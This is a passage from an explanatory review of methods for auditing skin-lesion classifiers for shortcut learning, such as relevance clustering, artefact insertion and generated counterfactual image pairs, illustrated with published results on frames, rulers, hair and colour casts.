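The white balance of the photographs also varied, so Mikołajczyk and colleagues applied adaptive histogram equalisation, which spreads out the pixel values in each part of an image so that dark and light values are more evenly represented. This makes lesions easier to compare, but a search for colour confounds needs to detect differences in white balance. If a network had learned that bluish photographs usually show moles, evening out the colours could prevent the clustering from revealing the link.

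The step did not remove all the colour information, since the images on their own still formed groups based mostly on colour. Adding the maps weakened the influence of colour and white balance. The researchers counted this as an improvement, which it is for finding frames and rulers. But it also makes a colour cast harder to find, so GEBI's failure to find one is weak evidence that the network did not rely on one.

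### Clustering internal scores

Layer-wise relevance propagation scores every neuron between the output and the pixels. Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to these internal scores, and *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on medical images.

Their main skin experiment used ResNet50, a common network design, and the ISIC 2019 images. They added an artificial black circle, like the view through a microscope, to 20% of the melanoma images. They analysed only the melanoma images, because including other diagnoses might have produced one group per diagnosis.

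Each layer of the network has many channels, and each channel gives a score for a visual pattern at each position in the picture. Pahde and colleagues kept only the highest score in each channel. This discards the position, so a ruler at the top of one picture and a ruler at the side of another can produce similar scores.

With ordinary pixel maps, the images with black circles formed a group, but the images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot. With the internal scores, the images with rulers formed a group too. This fits the explanation that SpRAy had missed the rulers because their position varied.

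The same approach found groups of real artefacts in other diagnoses. Among moles it found plasters, and among benign keratoses it found ink and the white reflections that Barata and colleagues had noticed by eye. But a group within one diagnosis doesn't show that the artefact is more common there than elsewhere. Ink generally appears with suspicious lesions, so interpreting the ink group would require counting ink in every diagnosis.

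### Unusual neurons and typical explanations

Researchers can also group neurons instead of images. Pahde and colleagues treated two neurons as similar if they mattered for the same images, and looked for small groups that stood apart from the rest. They interpreted a neuron by looking at the images for which it mattered most.

For melanoma, one such group responded to rulers and another to a blueish tint. The tint has no particular location and did not appear as a group of images. It may not be a confound, because blue areas inside a lesion can be a real sign of melanoma. The researchers did not test whether changing the amount of blue in the photographs affected the diagnosis.

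A related method, Data-agnostic Representation Analysis (DORA), compares neurons by what activates them. It finds or generates images that strongly activate one neuron, then records how strongly the other neurons respond to those images. A person then examines the neurons whose records differ most from the rest. DORA needs no dataset if it generates the images. In Pahde and colleagues' melanoma test, it identified neurons that respond to rulers and white hair. But an active neuron may have little effect on the diagnosis, so DORA is better at finding what a network can detect than what it relies on.

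All of these searches for outliers can miss a shortcut that appears in much of the data. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the heart recordings that showed one condition. The noisy recordings formed a group, but they were too common to stand out as outliers.

Prototypical Concept-based Explanations (PCX) avoids this problem by describing the typical ways a network reaches a diagnosis. It fits several overlapping bell-shaped distributions to the internal scores for all images of one class, and the centre of each distribution is a prototype. A person then looks at the images closest to each prototype and the neurons that mattered most for them. In the heart recordings, one prototype depended on the noise and covered 50% of the test data, the same share that the researchers had altered.

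PCX also produced a prototype for moles in which red skin was important. This is consistent with the red tint that Dreyer and colleagues found in a different classifier.

No single method found everything, as Pahde and colleagues' results show:

| Feature | Images grouped by internal scores | Neurons grouped by relevance | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers, melanoma | Separate group | Separate group | – |
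| Blueish tint, melanoma | – | Separate group | – |
| Plasters, moles | Separate group | Separate group | – |
| Red skin, moles | – | – | Prototype |
| Reflections, benign keratosis | Separate group | Separate group | – |
| Pacemakers, chest X-rays | Separate group | Separate group | No clear prototype |
| Added brightness, chest X-rays | Separate group | Not found | Prototype |

A dash means that they did not report the feature for that method, which doesn't always mean that the method missed it.

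The brightness result matters for colour casts because brightness and colour casts both affect the whole image. Neurons that responded to brightness were hard to recognise from their example images, which just looked like X-rays. Grouping the images worked better. Grouping also worked better with a vision transformer, whose neurons are harder to interpret because their values can be negative as well as positive.

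Pahde and colleagues conclude that at least one method detected each artefact they considered. But they had planted some of these artefacts and knew of others from earlier work, so they knew what to look for in the plots. A developer without that knowledge would have to examine every group from every method, and the results don't include a false alarm rate, so it is unclear how much work that would take.

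Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy independently in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, with less encouraging results. They used it to label images by whether they contained a confound, so that correction methods could use the labels. They found that it struggled when the features were complex or when some combinations of diagnosis and confound were very rare. Rare combinations, such as a melanoma beside a coloured patch, are often the most important. Even so, they knew of no broadly suitable alternative for this task apart from labelling by hand.

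### Using one group to find more images

A cluster usually contains only some of the images with an artefact. Pahde and colleagues use those images to train a concept vector, h, for the artefact, such as a ruler. They then score every other image x:

s = h · a(x)

Here a(x) is the list of activations the image produces in one layer. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If h is (0.8, 0.6, 0), an image with activations (2, 1, 5) scores 2.2 and one with (0.5, 0.5, 6) scores 0.7. The third activation has no effect because it is unrelated to rulers. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels, trains a new concept vector and repeats.

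Pahde and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on the single best neuron. They measured both with AUC and with average precision, which is close to 1 only if nearly all the images at the top of the list contain the artefact. These are the results for the third of ResNet50's four blocks of layers:

| Artefact | AUC, concept vector | AUC, best neuron | Average precision, concept vector | Average precision, best neuron |
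|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Ruler | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Added black circle | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

Average precision is more informative than AUC for rare artefacts. The test set had about 2,500 skin images. If 1% of them, or about 25 images, contained rulers, a ranking with an AUC of 0.99 would still place an average of about 25 images without rulers above each ruler image.

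The results also depend on the layer. In an early layer of VGG16, the concept vector for pacemakers had an average precision of 0.16, compared with 0.87 in a later one. In the last block of ResNet50, a single neuron did better on pacemakers than the concept vector (0.95 against 0.77). A developer needs some labelled images to make this choice, so the method reduces manual labelling but doesn't eliminate it.

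The ranking also exposed mistakes in the existing labels. Some high-scoring images without a ruler label contained rulers, and one without an ink label contained barely visible ink. These omissions help explain why the hand-made labels for the ISIC 2019 images marked far fewer rulers than Wegley and colleagues counted, though a few examples can't account for a tenfold difference. The average precision for rulers may also be too low, because the test counts an unlabelled ruler as an error.

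The researchers then used the concept vectors to draw heat maps showing where an artefact was. For the added black circle, the networks responded to its edge rather than the whole dark area, so the maps overlapped poorly with the true region, scoring at best 0.16 on intersection over union, where 1 is a perfect match. A person who expected the dark corners to be highlighted could have misread such a map. Pahde and colleagues then used the labels and maps to correct the networks.

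### Grouping images by error

Slice discovery starts from a model's mistakes instead of its internal scores. It looks for slices, which are groups of images with something in common, where the model does much worse than average. A program runs the model on images with known diagnoses and records the errors. It turns each image into an embedding, using the model itself or another network, and searches for groups with similar embeddings and a high error rate. A person looks at each group and tries to work out what the images share.

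If the embeddings come from another network, this method needs only the model's answers, so it can work on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret. Unlike SpRAy, it needs the correct diagnosis for each image. It can find only confounds that the embedding represents, so an embedding that ignores small colour differences will not group images with the same colour cast.

In the invented collection from the first section, the rule "frame means melanoma" gets 32.5% of the 1,000 images wrong. It misclassifies all 25 benign lesions with frames and all 300 melanomas without them, but correctly classifies the other 475 benign lesions and 200 melanomas. If the embeddings distinguish framed from unframed images, a program should find the 25 framed benign lesions, and a person would quickly notice the frames. The 300 melanomas would be harder to interpret, because a person would have to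 notice that frames are missing. A real network also uses the lesion, so its error rates would differ less between groups.

A group of images can have a high error rate by chance. Suppose a model makes errors on 15% of images at random and a program divides 1,000 images into 50 groups of 20. On average, about one group will contain seven or more errors, a rate of at least 35%. A program that searches for groups with many errors is even more likely to find them. Researchers can guard against this by describing the group in words, collecting new images that fit the description, and checking whether the model also does badly on those.

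Errors in a slice can come from rare diseases, blurred photographs or wrong labels as well as confounds. Some correction methods don't identify the cause. Delzer and Bender describe one type that trains a model, treats the images it gets wrong as a stand-in for underrepresented groups, and gives those images more weight when training the final model. This can help without identifying the confound, but it also gives more weight to images with wrong labels.

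The most serious gap is that a shortcut causes few errors when the confound and the diagnosis almost always occur together. Nauta and colleagues' network, for example, wrongly flagged almost none of the benign lesions with coloured patches but nearly half of those without. A search for errors would therefore lead to benign lesions without patches. The shortcut is dangerous for melanomas with a patch beside them, but the collection had no such images until the researchers made them.

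## Inserting a suspected artefact and measuring the change

Researchers can test a suspected artefact by adding it to images that lack it. Mikołajczyk and colleagues (2020) developed this idea into a test called counterfactual bias insertion. They paste the artefact into every test image, run the trained model on both versions of each image, and compare the outputs.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs, and a search of its heat maps turns up a group of dogs behind bars but no cats behind bars. The researcher suspects that the model treats bars as a sign of a dog, so they add bars to every picture and measure the change in the output. A large average change supports the suspicion.

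### Measuring the change

Let f(x) be the model's probability of malignancy for image x, and let x′ be the same image with the artefact added. For N images,

mean change = (1/N) · Σ |f(x′) − f(x)|

share switched = (1/N) · Σ s(x)

where s(x) is 1 if the two outputs fall on opposite sides of the cut-off and 0 if they don't.

Suppose a black frame changes the outputs for three benign lesions from 0.10, 0.30 and 0.45 to 0.42, 0.65 and 0.40. The absolute changes are 0.32, 0.35 and 0.05, so the mean is 0.24, or 24 percentage points. At a cut-off of 0.5, only the second lesion's diagnosis switches, or one third of the total, even though the first lesion's output rises almost as much.

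The vertical bars in the first formula remove the direction of each change. Without them, the average in this example would be 0.21, because the third lesion's change would partly cancel the others. Nauta and colleagues used the version with bars for their coloured patches and counted separately how many outputs moved towards the wrong diagnosis. Mikołajczyk and colleagues describe the change only as the difference between the two predictions, which fits either version.

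### Why inserting is easier than removing

To remove an artefact, a researcher has to find its exact outline and then fill in the skin behind it. Nauta and colleagues started with existing outlines of the patches, but some were slightly too small. If a rim of blue is left over, an inpainting network may restore the patch, so they enlarged every outline first. They also had to retrain the network, which had been trained to repair photographs of celebrities' faces. Hair is harder to remove because it can cross the lesion, and the network would then have to generate diseased skin.

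Inserting an artefact requires only a picture of it and a place to put it. The method also works on images that never had the artefact, so it can create combinations missing from the collection.

### Frames, rulers and red circles

The 2020 experiment used a DenseNet121, a common network design, with an AUC of 0.869. Mikołajczyk and colleagues suspected black frames and rulers because of the clusters described in the previous section. They added the same frame to every image, and placed rulers at slightly different sizes, angles and positions.

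They also inserted a red circle at random places on the skin or the lesion. No such circle occurs naturally in the skin collections they considered, so the network could not have learned to associate it with a diagnosis. Each test used 884 images:

| Inserted mark | Lesions | Average change (points) | Largest change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.8 | 62.4 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.0 | 63.7 |
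| Ruler | Malignant | 2.2 | 22.0 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.2 | 19.9 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.5 | 12.8 |

The frame raised the network's malignancy scores. With it, the network called 228 of the 884 benign lesions malignant, up from 31, so 22.3% of them switched. Specificity fell from 96.5% to 74.2%, although the frame usually covered no part of the lesion. Many more benign lesions would probably have switched if most had not started with low scores. A lesion that starts at 0.10 and rises by the average amount reaches 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.5 but above the 0.4 that Nauta and colleagues used.

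On average, the red circle changed the outputs about as much as the ruler did, so the ruler's small average effect is evidence only of a reaction to any foreign mark, not of a shortcut specific to rulers. However, rulers produced larger changes in at least one image of each kind, and in a few cases they switched the diagnosis from malignant to benign.

The circle is an imperfect control. It switched about 1.5% of images from benign to malignant, and Mikołajczyk and colleagues suggest it may resemble the dots and blobs in some melanomas. If so, part of its effect came from looking like disease, and a meaningless mark would switch fewer images. The circle is also a poor match for the frame, which changes the whole edge of the picture. A border of the same size as the frame, in a colour absent from the training images, would be a better comparison.

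Even so, the frame's effect was more than ten times the circle's. Its direction also fits the ISIC images that the group later labelled, where frames are about five times as common on malignant lesions. Reliance on frames is the most likely explanation.

### Results with different frames and rulers

An obvious objection is that every pasted frame was identical, so the result might reflect something peculiar to that frame. In their 2022 paper, Mikołajczyk and colleagues used five frames, five rulers and five versions each of short, medium and dense hair. They copied the hair and rulers from real photographs. Their new network, an EfficientNet-B2, had learned from 30,118 ISIC images, and they tested it on another 7,530, of which 1,021 were malignant. These are the average numbers of images that switched:

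| Inserted artefact | All switches | Standard deviation across versions | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 129 | 119 | 24 (2.4%) | 104 (1.6%) |
| Ruler | 81 | 87 | 76 (7.5%) | 5 (0.1%) |
| Dense hair | 109 | 34 | 90 (8.8%) | 19 (0.3%) |
| Medium hair | 27 | 7 | 17 (1.6%) | 10 (0.2%) |
| Short hair | 77 | 99 | 67 (6.5%) | 10 (0.2%) |

The objection was sound. For frames, the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average, so the choice of frame mattered a lot. Thin frames usually switched diagnoses from malignant to benign, and large ones from benign to malignant. Winkler and colleagues had found similar differences between manufacturers' scale bars in a commercial classifier.

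The new network also reacted much less to frames than the old one did, with only 1.6% of benign lesions switching classification to malignant, compared with 22.3% in 2020. The 1.6% is an average over five frames, but even if one frame had caused all the switches, it would have switched only 8% of the benign lesions, so averaging can't explain the whole gap. The network design, the training images and the frames all differed, so it is unclear which of them caused the drop.

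The ruler result is harder to explain as a shortcut. Rulers are somewhat more common beside malignant lesions in the group's own counts, so a network that had learned this association should classify more lesions as malignant when a ruler appears, but this one classified fewer as malignant. It may have responded to the pasted rulers as unfamiliar objects, or learned a narrower pattern, such as one type of ruler that appears mostly beside moles. The effect of dense hair is simpler to explain, because the hair hides much of the lesion.

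A network can also switch many diagnoses because it is generally unreliable. The least accurate network in the study was one the researchers trained only on computer-generated images, in which frames were again much more common on malignant lesions. Adding frames switched 413 of its diagnoses, but 297 of those went from malignant to benign, the opposite of what the association in its training data would predict. Adding dense hair switched 1,089. Counting the switches in each direction helps to distinguish a learned association from general unreliability.

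The test may also understate reliance on artefacts. Mikołajczyk and Grochowski later noted in *Mitigating bias with Targeted Data Augmentations* that they added artefacts even to images that already had them. Adding a second frame to an image that already has one may barely change the prediction, which would lower the average change.

### Objects unlike anything in training

A pasted object may disrupt a network's predictions simply because it is unfamiliar, a problem that *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* also raises for blocks of solid colour. A pasted copy may also lack information that the real artefact contains. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* reports that real dark corners may contain traces that are invisible to the eye but that a network could use. A plain black frame would not reproduce these traces, so a network that relied on them might pass the test.

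Pasting patches into images for the network that Nauta and colleagues retrained without patches is a better control than inserting a red circle, because the inserted object stays the same. The patches changed the prediction from malignant to benign for 33.5% of malignant images with that network and 69.5% with the original, so roughly half of the original effect may have been a reaction to an unfamiliar object. This control requires the training images and a second round of training.

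Another approach is to make the artefact more realistic. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, point out that hair added to a finished photograph doesn't interact with the light that fell on the skin. Their simulator, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, builds a three-dimensional model of skin with a lesion and adds the artefact to the scene before rendering the image. To make a dark frame, for example, it places a black ring below the virtual camera. It can render the same scene with and without the artefact, in about two minutes per image.

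The researchers used these images to train programs that outline lesions, not to test whether a classifier relies on artefacts. In such a test, the light would be realistic, but the skin and the lesion would be artificial as well as the artefact. Sizikova and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified models can produce unrealistic images.

### Artefacts drawn by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It can also redraw part of an existing photograph, so a ruler added this way can match the surrounding light and skin better than a pasted one.

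In *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, Jin and Ghassemi (2025) used a diffusion model to add one artefact at a time to images used for melanoma classification, so that they could compare each image with and without the artefact. The images came from ISIC's 2018 competition, HAM10000 and PH2 (200 dermoscopic images). The classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artefacts.

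This agrees with the clinical tests of ink and scale bars and with Nauta and colleagues' results for patches. It fits less well with the 2020 experiment, where rulers had little effect on average. The difference could be due to the more realistic rulers or to the classifiers. A ranking of artefacts also doesn't show how many diagnoses each would change.

In the other half of their study, Jin and Ghassemi separated artefacts from lesions by hiding regions of the image or filtering out coarse or fine detail. Classifiers trained on whole images did better than those trained on the lesion or background alone. Coarse features, such as broad areas of colour, were essential for recognising melanoma. An artefact that covers a broad area could therefore interfere with the coarse information the classifier needs to recognise the disease.

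A diffusion model may change more of an image than the researcher intended. To limit this, Weng, Pegios and colleagues restrict changes to a masked area when they add or remove a suspected shortcut. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model with seven adjustable settings, one for each structure in a checklist that doctors use to assess moles. These structures are signs of disease, not artefacts, but the same problem applies. When the researchers raised the pigmentation setting, a separate network's scores rose more for blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue area, than for pigmentation itself.

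Rahman and colleagues also used a stricter version of the red-circle control. They trained 18 networks on shuffled diagnoses, so the networks had no reliable way to learn what melanoma looks like. Even so, 13% of the individual tests on them found a statistically significant rise in the melanoma score. Eleven of the 18 responded most strongly to pigmentation, as did most of the real melanoma classifiers. The real classifiers differed only in the size of their response, which was about four times as large after adjusting for the normal variation in each network's outputs. A significant change after an edit is therefore weak evidence until researchers compare it with the response of networks that could not have learned the association.

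### Reflections, colour and skin tone

A white reflection depends on the shape of the skin and the position of the lamp, and it often lies on the lesion. Pasting one there hides part of the lesion, so a change in the output could come from the reflection or from the loss of what it covers. Skin tone is even harder to change on its own, because recolouring only the surrounding skin changes its contrast with the lesion, while recolouring the whole image changes the lesion as well.

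For features that affect the whole picture, researchers can vary the strength of the change instead of pasting in an object. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) did this with blur, colour and lighting in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*. They controlled each with a single number and measured the accuracy of two networks over a range of values. This kind of test shows developers how strong a colour cast has to be before it causes errors. But a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the network had learned to use colour as a shortcut, since a strong cast can also hide the lesion's own colours.

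Rahman and colleagues tested colour by generating the same image with different overall colours. This multiplied or divided the predicted odds of melanoma by an average of 2.3 to 12, depending on the classifier. An increase of that size would raise a predicted probability of 20% to between 37% and 75%. Darker images also got higher melanoma scores. The changes affected the whole image, including the lesion, so the test can't distinguish a reaction to lighting from a medically reasonable reaction to a darker lesion.

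### Choosing what to insert

Counterfactual bias insertion can provide evidence that a model relies on a particular feature, but someone has to name the feature first, and it may combine several properties. A frame, for example, darkens the corners, lowers the average brightness and adds a sharp edge. In Pahde and colleagues' experiment, the networks responded more to the edge of an artificial black circle than to the dark area. Pasting in a blurred or grey frame could help show which of these properties a model relies on.

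A model can also do well when tested with many artefacts and still rely on one that nobody included. Testing Nauta and colleagues' network with all 25 frames, rulers and hair patterns from the 2022 paper would not have identified the coloured patches as a problem.

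## Generated image pairs read by dermatologists

A generative model can alter an image without anyone choosing what to insert. Researchers train it to redraw a photograph so that a particular classifier's output rises or falls but the photograph otherwise stays the same. They then make two versions of one lesion image, one that the classifier labels benign and one it labels malignant. The two should differ in the features the classifier relies on, and dermatologists describe the differences they see.

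In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method on five skin classifiers. They had first tried three kinds of attribution map, which showed little more than that a classifier might be focusing on the lesion. Su-In Lee, who worked on the study, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps don't capture skin features that can overlap and appear as differences in texture and tone.

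### Training a generator against a classifier

DeGrave and colleagues adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. The generator receives an image and a target, which is one of ten ranges for the classifier's output (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). The classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to reduce a penalty with three parts:

penalty = realism + target + 3 · reconstruction

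The realism part of the generator's penalty depends on a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The penalty rises when the discriminator identifies them correctly. Without this part, the generator could change the classifier's output by adding pixel patterns that mean nothing to a dermatologist. The target part grows with the distance between the classifier's output for the new image and the middle of the requested range. Without it, the generator could return the original photograph.

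The reconstruction part stops the generator from swapping the lesion for a different one. Suppose the classifier scores a lesion 0.23 and the target range is 0.9 to 1, the highest. The generator redraws the image to score about 0.95, then redraws the result to score in the original range, 0.2 to 0.3. The second redrawing should match the original photograph, which is only possible if the first kept most of the original's details.

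DeGrave and colleagues chose the weight of 3 by eye. The original method used 100, and they lowered it until people could see the changes.

They also changed the discriminator. In the original method, it compares generated images with real images that received a similar score from the classifier. If high-scoring real images often contain rulers, the generator can learn to draw rulers in its high-scoring images, even if rulers don't affect the classifier's score. The new discriminator compares generated images with real images of any score, so adding a ruler that doesn't affect the score doesn't help the generator.

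To test directly whether the method would mistake a correlation in the images for something the classifier relied on, the researchers trained a melanoma classifier on images without a red dot, then added a dot to the corner of every melanoma image used to train two generators. The generator with the original kind of discriminator altered the dot, which could have misled someone into thinking that the classifier relied on it. The generator with the new discriminator left the dot unchanged. The test used only one small, artificial mark.

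### Five classifiers and two dermatologists

The five classifiers came from universities, app stores and a competition:

| Classifier | Origin | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Academic | Dermoscopic and clinical |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic; a later version has approval in Europe | Clinical |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Not published |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Not published |
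| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

The competition winner combined 90 networks, too many to analyse in this way, so DeGrave and colleagues trained a version with three. It was nearly as accurate (an AUC of 0.966 against 0.985) but may not rely on exactly the same features. The developers of some other well-known classifiers declined to share their models.

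The researchers used 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC's 2019 competition and 889 clinical photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k. All showed melanomas or benign lesions that resemble them. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each of the five classifiers on each set of images. Training each generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor. The Diverse Dermatology Images dataset included only 282 suitable photographs, too few to train a generator, so they used these to measure accuracy instead, and none of the classifiers did well.

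The researchers kept a pair of generated images only if the classifier labelled one benign and the other malignant, and two dermatologists found no visible flaws in either. They used an original photograph only if its pairs met these conditions for all five classifiers. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.

The same two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, read the pairs separately. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image that classifier had labelled malignant. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

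For each pair, the dermatologists first chose the image that looked more like melanoma. Then they listed the differences and recorded which image showed more of each feature. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The team grouped similar remarks, such as "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent", into a list. For later pairs, the dermatologists could choose from this list or add new features.

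The researchers used these remarks to score each feature in each direction, benign and malignant. The score was the share of all readings for one classifier in which the reader noted the feature in that direction. For example, if two people each read 100 photographs, there are 200 readings. If they noted more hair in the benign image in 60 readings and more in the malignant one in 20, hair would score 30% for benign and 10% for malignant. The researchers assigned a feature to one direction only if its score there was more than twice the other, so hair would count as a benign feature here.

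### What the dermatologists saw

The most common difference was a darker lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs for every classifier. These are some of the main results:

| Feature | Usual effect on the classifiers | Established sign for dermatologists? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | More malignant | Yes |
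| Atypical pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD | Yes |
| Blue-white veil | More malignant, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
| More textured surrounding skin | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma | No |
| Hair | More benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones | No |
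| Darker surrounding skin, in clinical photographs | More malignant for all five | No |

ModelDerm treated darker lesions as more benign only on dermoscopic images, a type it had not been trained on. On those images it also disagreed with the dermatologists more often than chance would predict about which lesion looked malignant. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most, but some of the other classifiers were more accurate, so a classifier that responds to the features dermatologists expect is not necessarily better.

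Skin texture is harder to judge than a ruler or an ink mark. DeGrave and colleagues note that grooves in the skin can be a clue to the patient's age, sun exposure or the part of the body, which can all matter to a diagnosis. But a lack of grooves can also mislead, and in one case it contributed to Scanoma labelling a benign lesion as melanoma.

In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou suggests that a training set may have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the results for hair in some clinical photographs, but not in the dermoscopic ones, where hair usually made the output more benign.

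ModelDerm and DeepDerm missed cancers on dark skin in the Stanford images. One possible explanation is that the classifiers had learned to treat dark skin as a sign of a benign lesion. The result for darker surrounding skin is evidence against this, but it is not conclusive, because the generators sometimes darkened only the rim of the lesion or an area in shadow. DeGrave and colleagues add that a generator may change skin tone and lighting together, so we can't tell from the pairs which of the two a classifier responded to.

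### Checking the effect of colour

The pink tint often covered the whole image, which suggested a difference in lighting or colour balance. To check, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a fixed amount in various directions and ran the five classifiers again. The effects of a pinker tint matched the pattern in the dermatologists' readings. For example, the tint made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant.

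This is good evidence that the classifiers respond to overall colour. The shift changed both the lesion and the surrounding skin, as in Dreyer and colleagues' test of a red cast, so the result doesn't show which part of the image mattered. In practice, a camera's white balance also changes the colour of both, and such a change shouldn't affect the diagnosis.

The check also shows that the scores don't measure how much a classifier relies on a feature. Dermatologists noticed a pinker background most often in the SIIM-ISIC pairs (42%), but DeepDerm's output changed the most, falling by 0.17. A feature's score also depends on how many images it is relevant to, how readily the generator draws it and how easily people notice it.

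No comparable check exists for skin texture, because the researchers had no reliable way to alter it without changing other features. The evidence that Scanoma and ModelDerm rely on texture is therefore weaker than the evidence on colour. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes such unconfirmed features more carefully than the original account, which stated that some classifiers base their decisions partly on atypical pigment networks. The later work states only that the generated images displayed these networks.

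### Changing one feature at a time

Each of these pairs can differ in several ways at once, and a striking change may distract people from a subtle one. A Google method called StylEx tries to separate the changes. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, applied it to eye photographs and chest X-rays in four steps:

1. Train a classifier and check that it performs well.
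2. Train a generator to copy images so closely that the classifier gives each copy the same output as the original.
3. Adjust the generator's internal settings one at a time, and keep those that most affect the classifier's output.
4. Show the resulting images to a panel of experts, who suggest what each change is and why it might matter.

Like DeGrave and colleagues' method, the second step penalises the generator for images that look unrealistic or differ from the original. But its third penalty is for changing the classifier's output, which encourages the generator to reproduce small details that the classifier uses and an ordinary image generator might leave out.

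In the third step, Lang and colleagues began with 5,952 settings and discarded 2,048 that tended to make coarse, unrealistic changes. They turned each remaining setting up and down on 1,000 images. A setting passed if it changed the classifier's output in a consistent direction and by more than 0.15 in enough images, usually about 10% of each class or 20% of one. Across eight classifiers, 42 settings passed.

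The panel for the eye photographs had two ophthalmologists, two machine learning engineers, two specialists in social factors and health, an expert in how people use computers, and a scientist with broad medical experience. Clinicians described each change first, then the social scientists added their views, and everyone reviewed the notes before a joint discussion.

One classifier predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outer eye. Its output rose when the generator made a person's eyeliner thicker and darker. The engineers described this change as eye make-up, and a medical expert pointed out that women wear more make-up and have lower haemoglobin on average, so the eyeliner was probably a confound. Lang and colleagues had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, which supports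 this explanation.

For another classifier, which predicted race from chest X-rays, the panel expected higher collarbones to make the classifier more likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones look higher in X-rays taken at a hospital bedside, and Black patients in the United States have higher hospitalisation rates. But higher collarbones made that prediction less likely. In this dataset, bedside X-rays made up 69% of the images of Black patients and 76% of those of white patients. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) confirm in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, a summary for Google, that the direction of the effect matches this difference.

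### How much a feature explains

Once people have named a feature, researchers still need to know how much it matters. The DREAM framework (Discovering and Explaining AI Mechanisms) addresses this for models that predict a patient's sex from a dermoscopic image. A melanoma classifier could use sex as a shortcut if melanoma were more common in one sex in its training data.

The DREAM researchers trained five networks on 45,924 ISIC images and tested them on 23,461 from other hospitals, where the average AUC was 0.78. They also showed that such a shortcut could harm a melanoma classifier. When melanoma was associated with one sex in the training images and the other in the test images, a moderate association reduced the classifier's AUC by about 6%.

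To find out how the networks predicted sex, the researchers grouped similar images and compared the group with the most predicted men to the one with the most predicted women. Hair was the obvious difference. After they retrained a network on images in which hair was equally common in both sexes, stickers on the skin stood out instead.

The researchers then generated 1,000 pairs of images, using a generator trained to produce dermoscopic images without reference to the classifier. For each pair, they started from random numbers that the generator turns into an image. They adjusted these numbers in small steps until the classifier predicted with more than 95% confidence that the patient was female, then did the same for male. About 60% of the starting points failed. From the pairs that worked, the researchers picked out further features, which a dermatologist confirmed.

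Their measure, "removal via balancing", doesn't remove anything from the images. It gives each test image a weight so that the feature is no longer associated with sex:

weight = 1 / probability of the patient's sex, given the feature

Suppose that 70 of 100 images with hair show men and 30 show women. Each man's image gets a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and each woman's a weight of 1/0.3, or 3.33. Both groups then have a total weight of 100, so hair no longer helps to predict sex. The researchers recalculate the AUC with these weights:

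share explained = (AUC before − AUC after) / (AUC before − 0.5)

Hair alone explained about 37% of the networks' performance above chance. Adding age, stickers, redness, rulers, pigmentation and gel raised this only to about 44%, so more than half of the performance remained unexplained. The full 44% corresponds to a fall in AUC from 0.78 to about 0.66.

The measure depends heavily on the auditing set. Stickers explained almost nothing, but only two test images had one, so the networks could have learned to use stickers without the test revealing it. Balancing one feature also partly balances any feature correlated with it. If hair is more common on certain parts of the body, some of the 37% could be due to body part. The measure shows how much of a network's success on these images a feature can account for, not how much the network relies on it.

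### Features that the method can miss

Generated image pairs can reveal a classifier's reliance on a feature only if the generator can reproduce that feature. The original version of DeGrave and colleagues' generator failed to reproduce hair, so it could not have shown that hair affected the classifiers. Their improved version could reproduce hair, but they acknowledge that their analysis reveals little about features that are rare in the images, such as patches. It might therefore miss a reliance on coloured patches as strong as that of Nauta and colleagues' network. DeGrave and colleagues defend this limit by saying that they wanted to know how the classifiers behave on realistic images, not on every possible image.

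Lang and colleagues expect StylEx to have trouble with clinical skin photographs because distance, background and lighting vary so much. Dermoscopic images are more uniform, and the DREAM researchers produced realistic ones with a generator of the same family.

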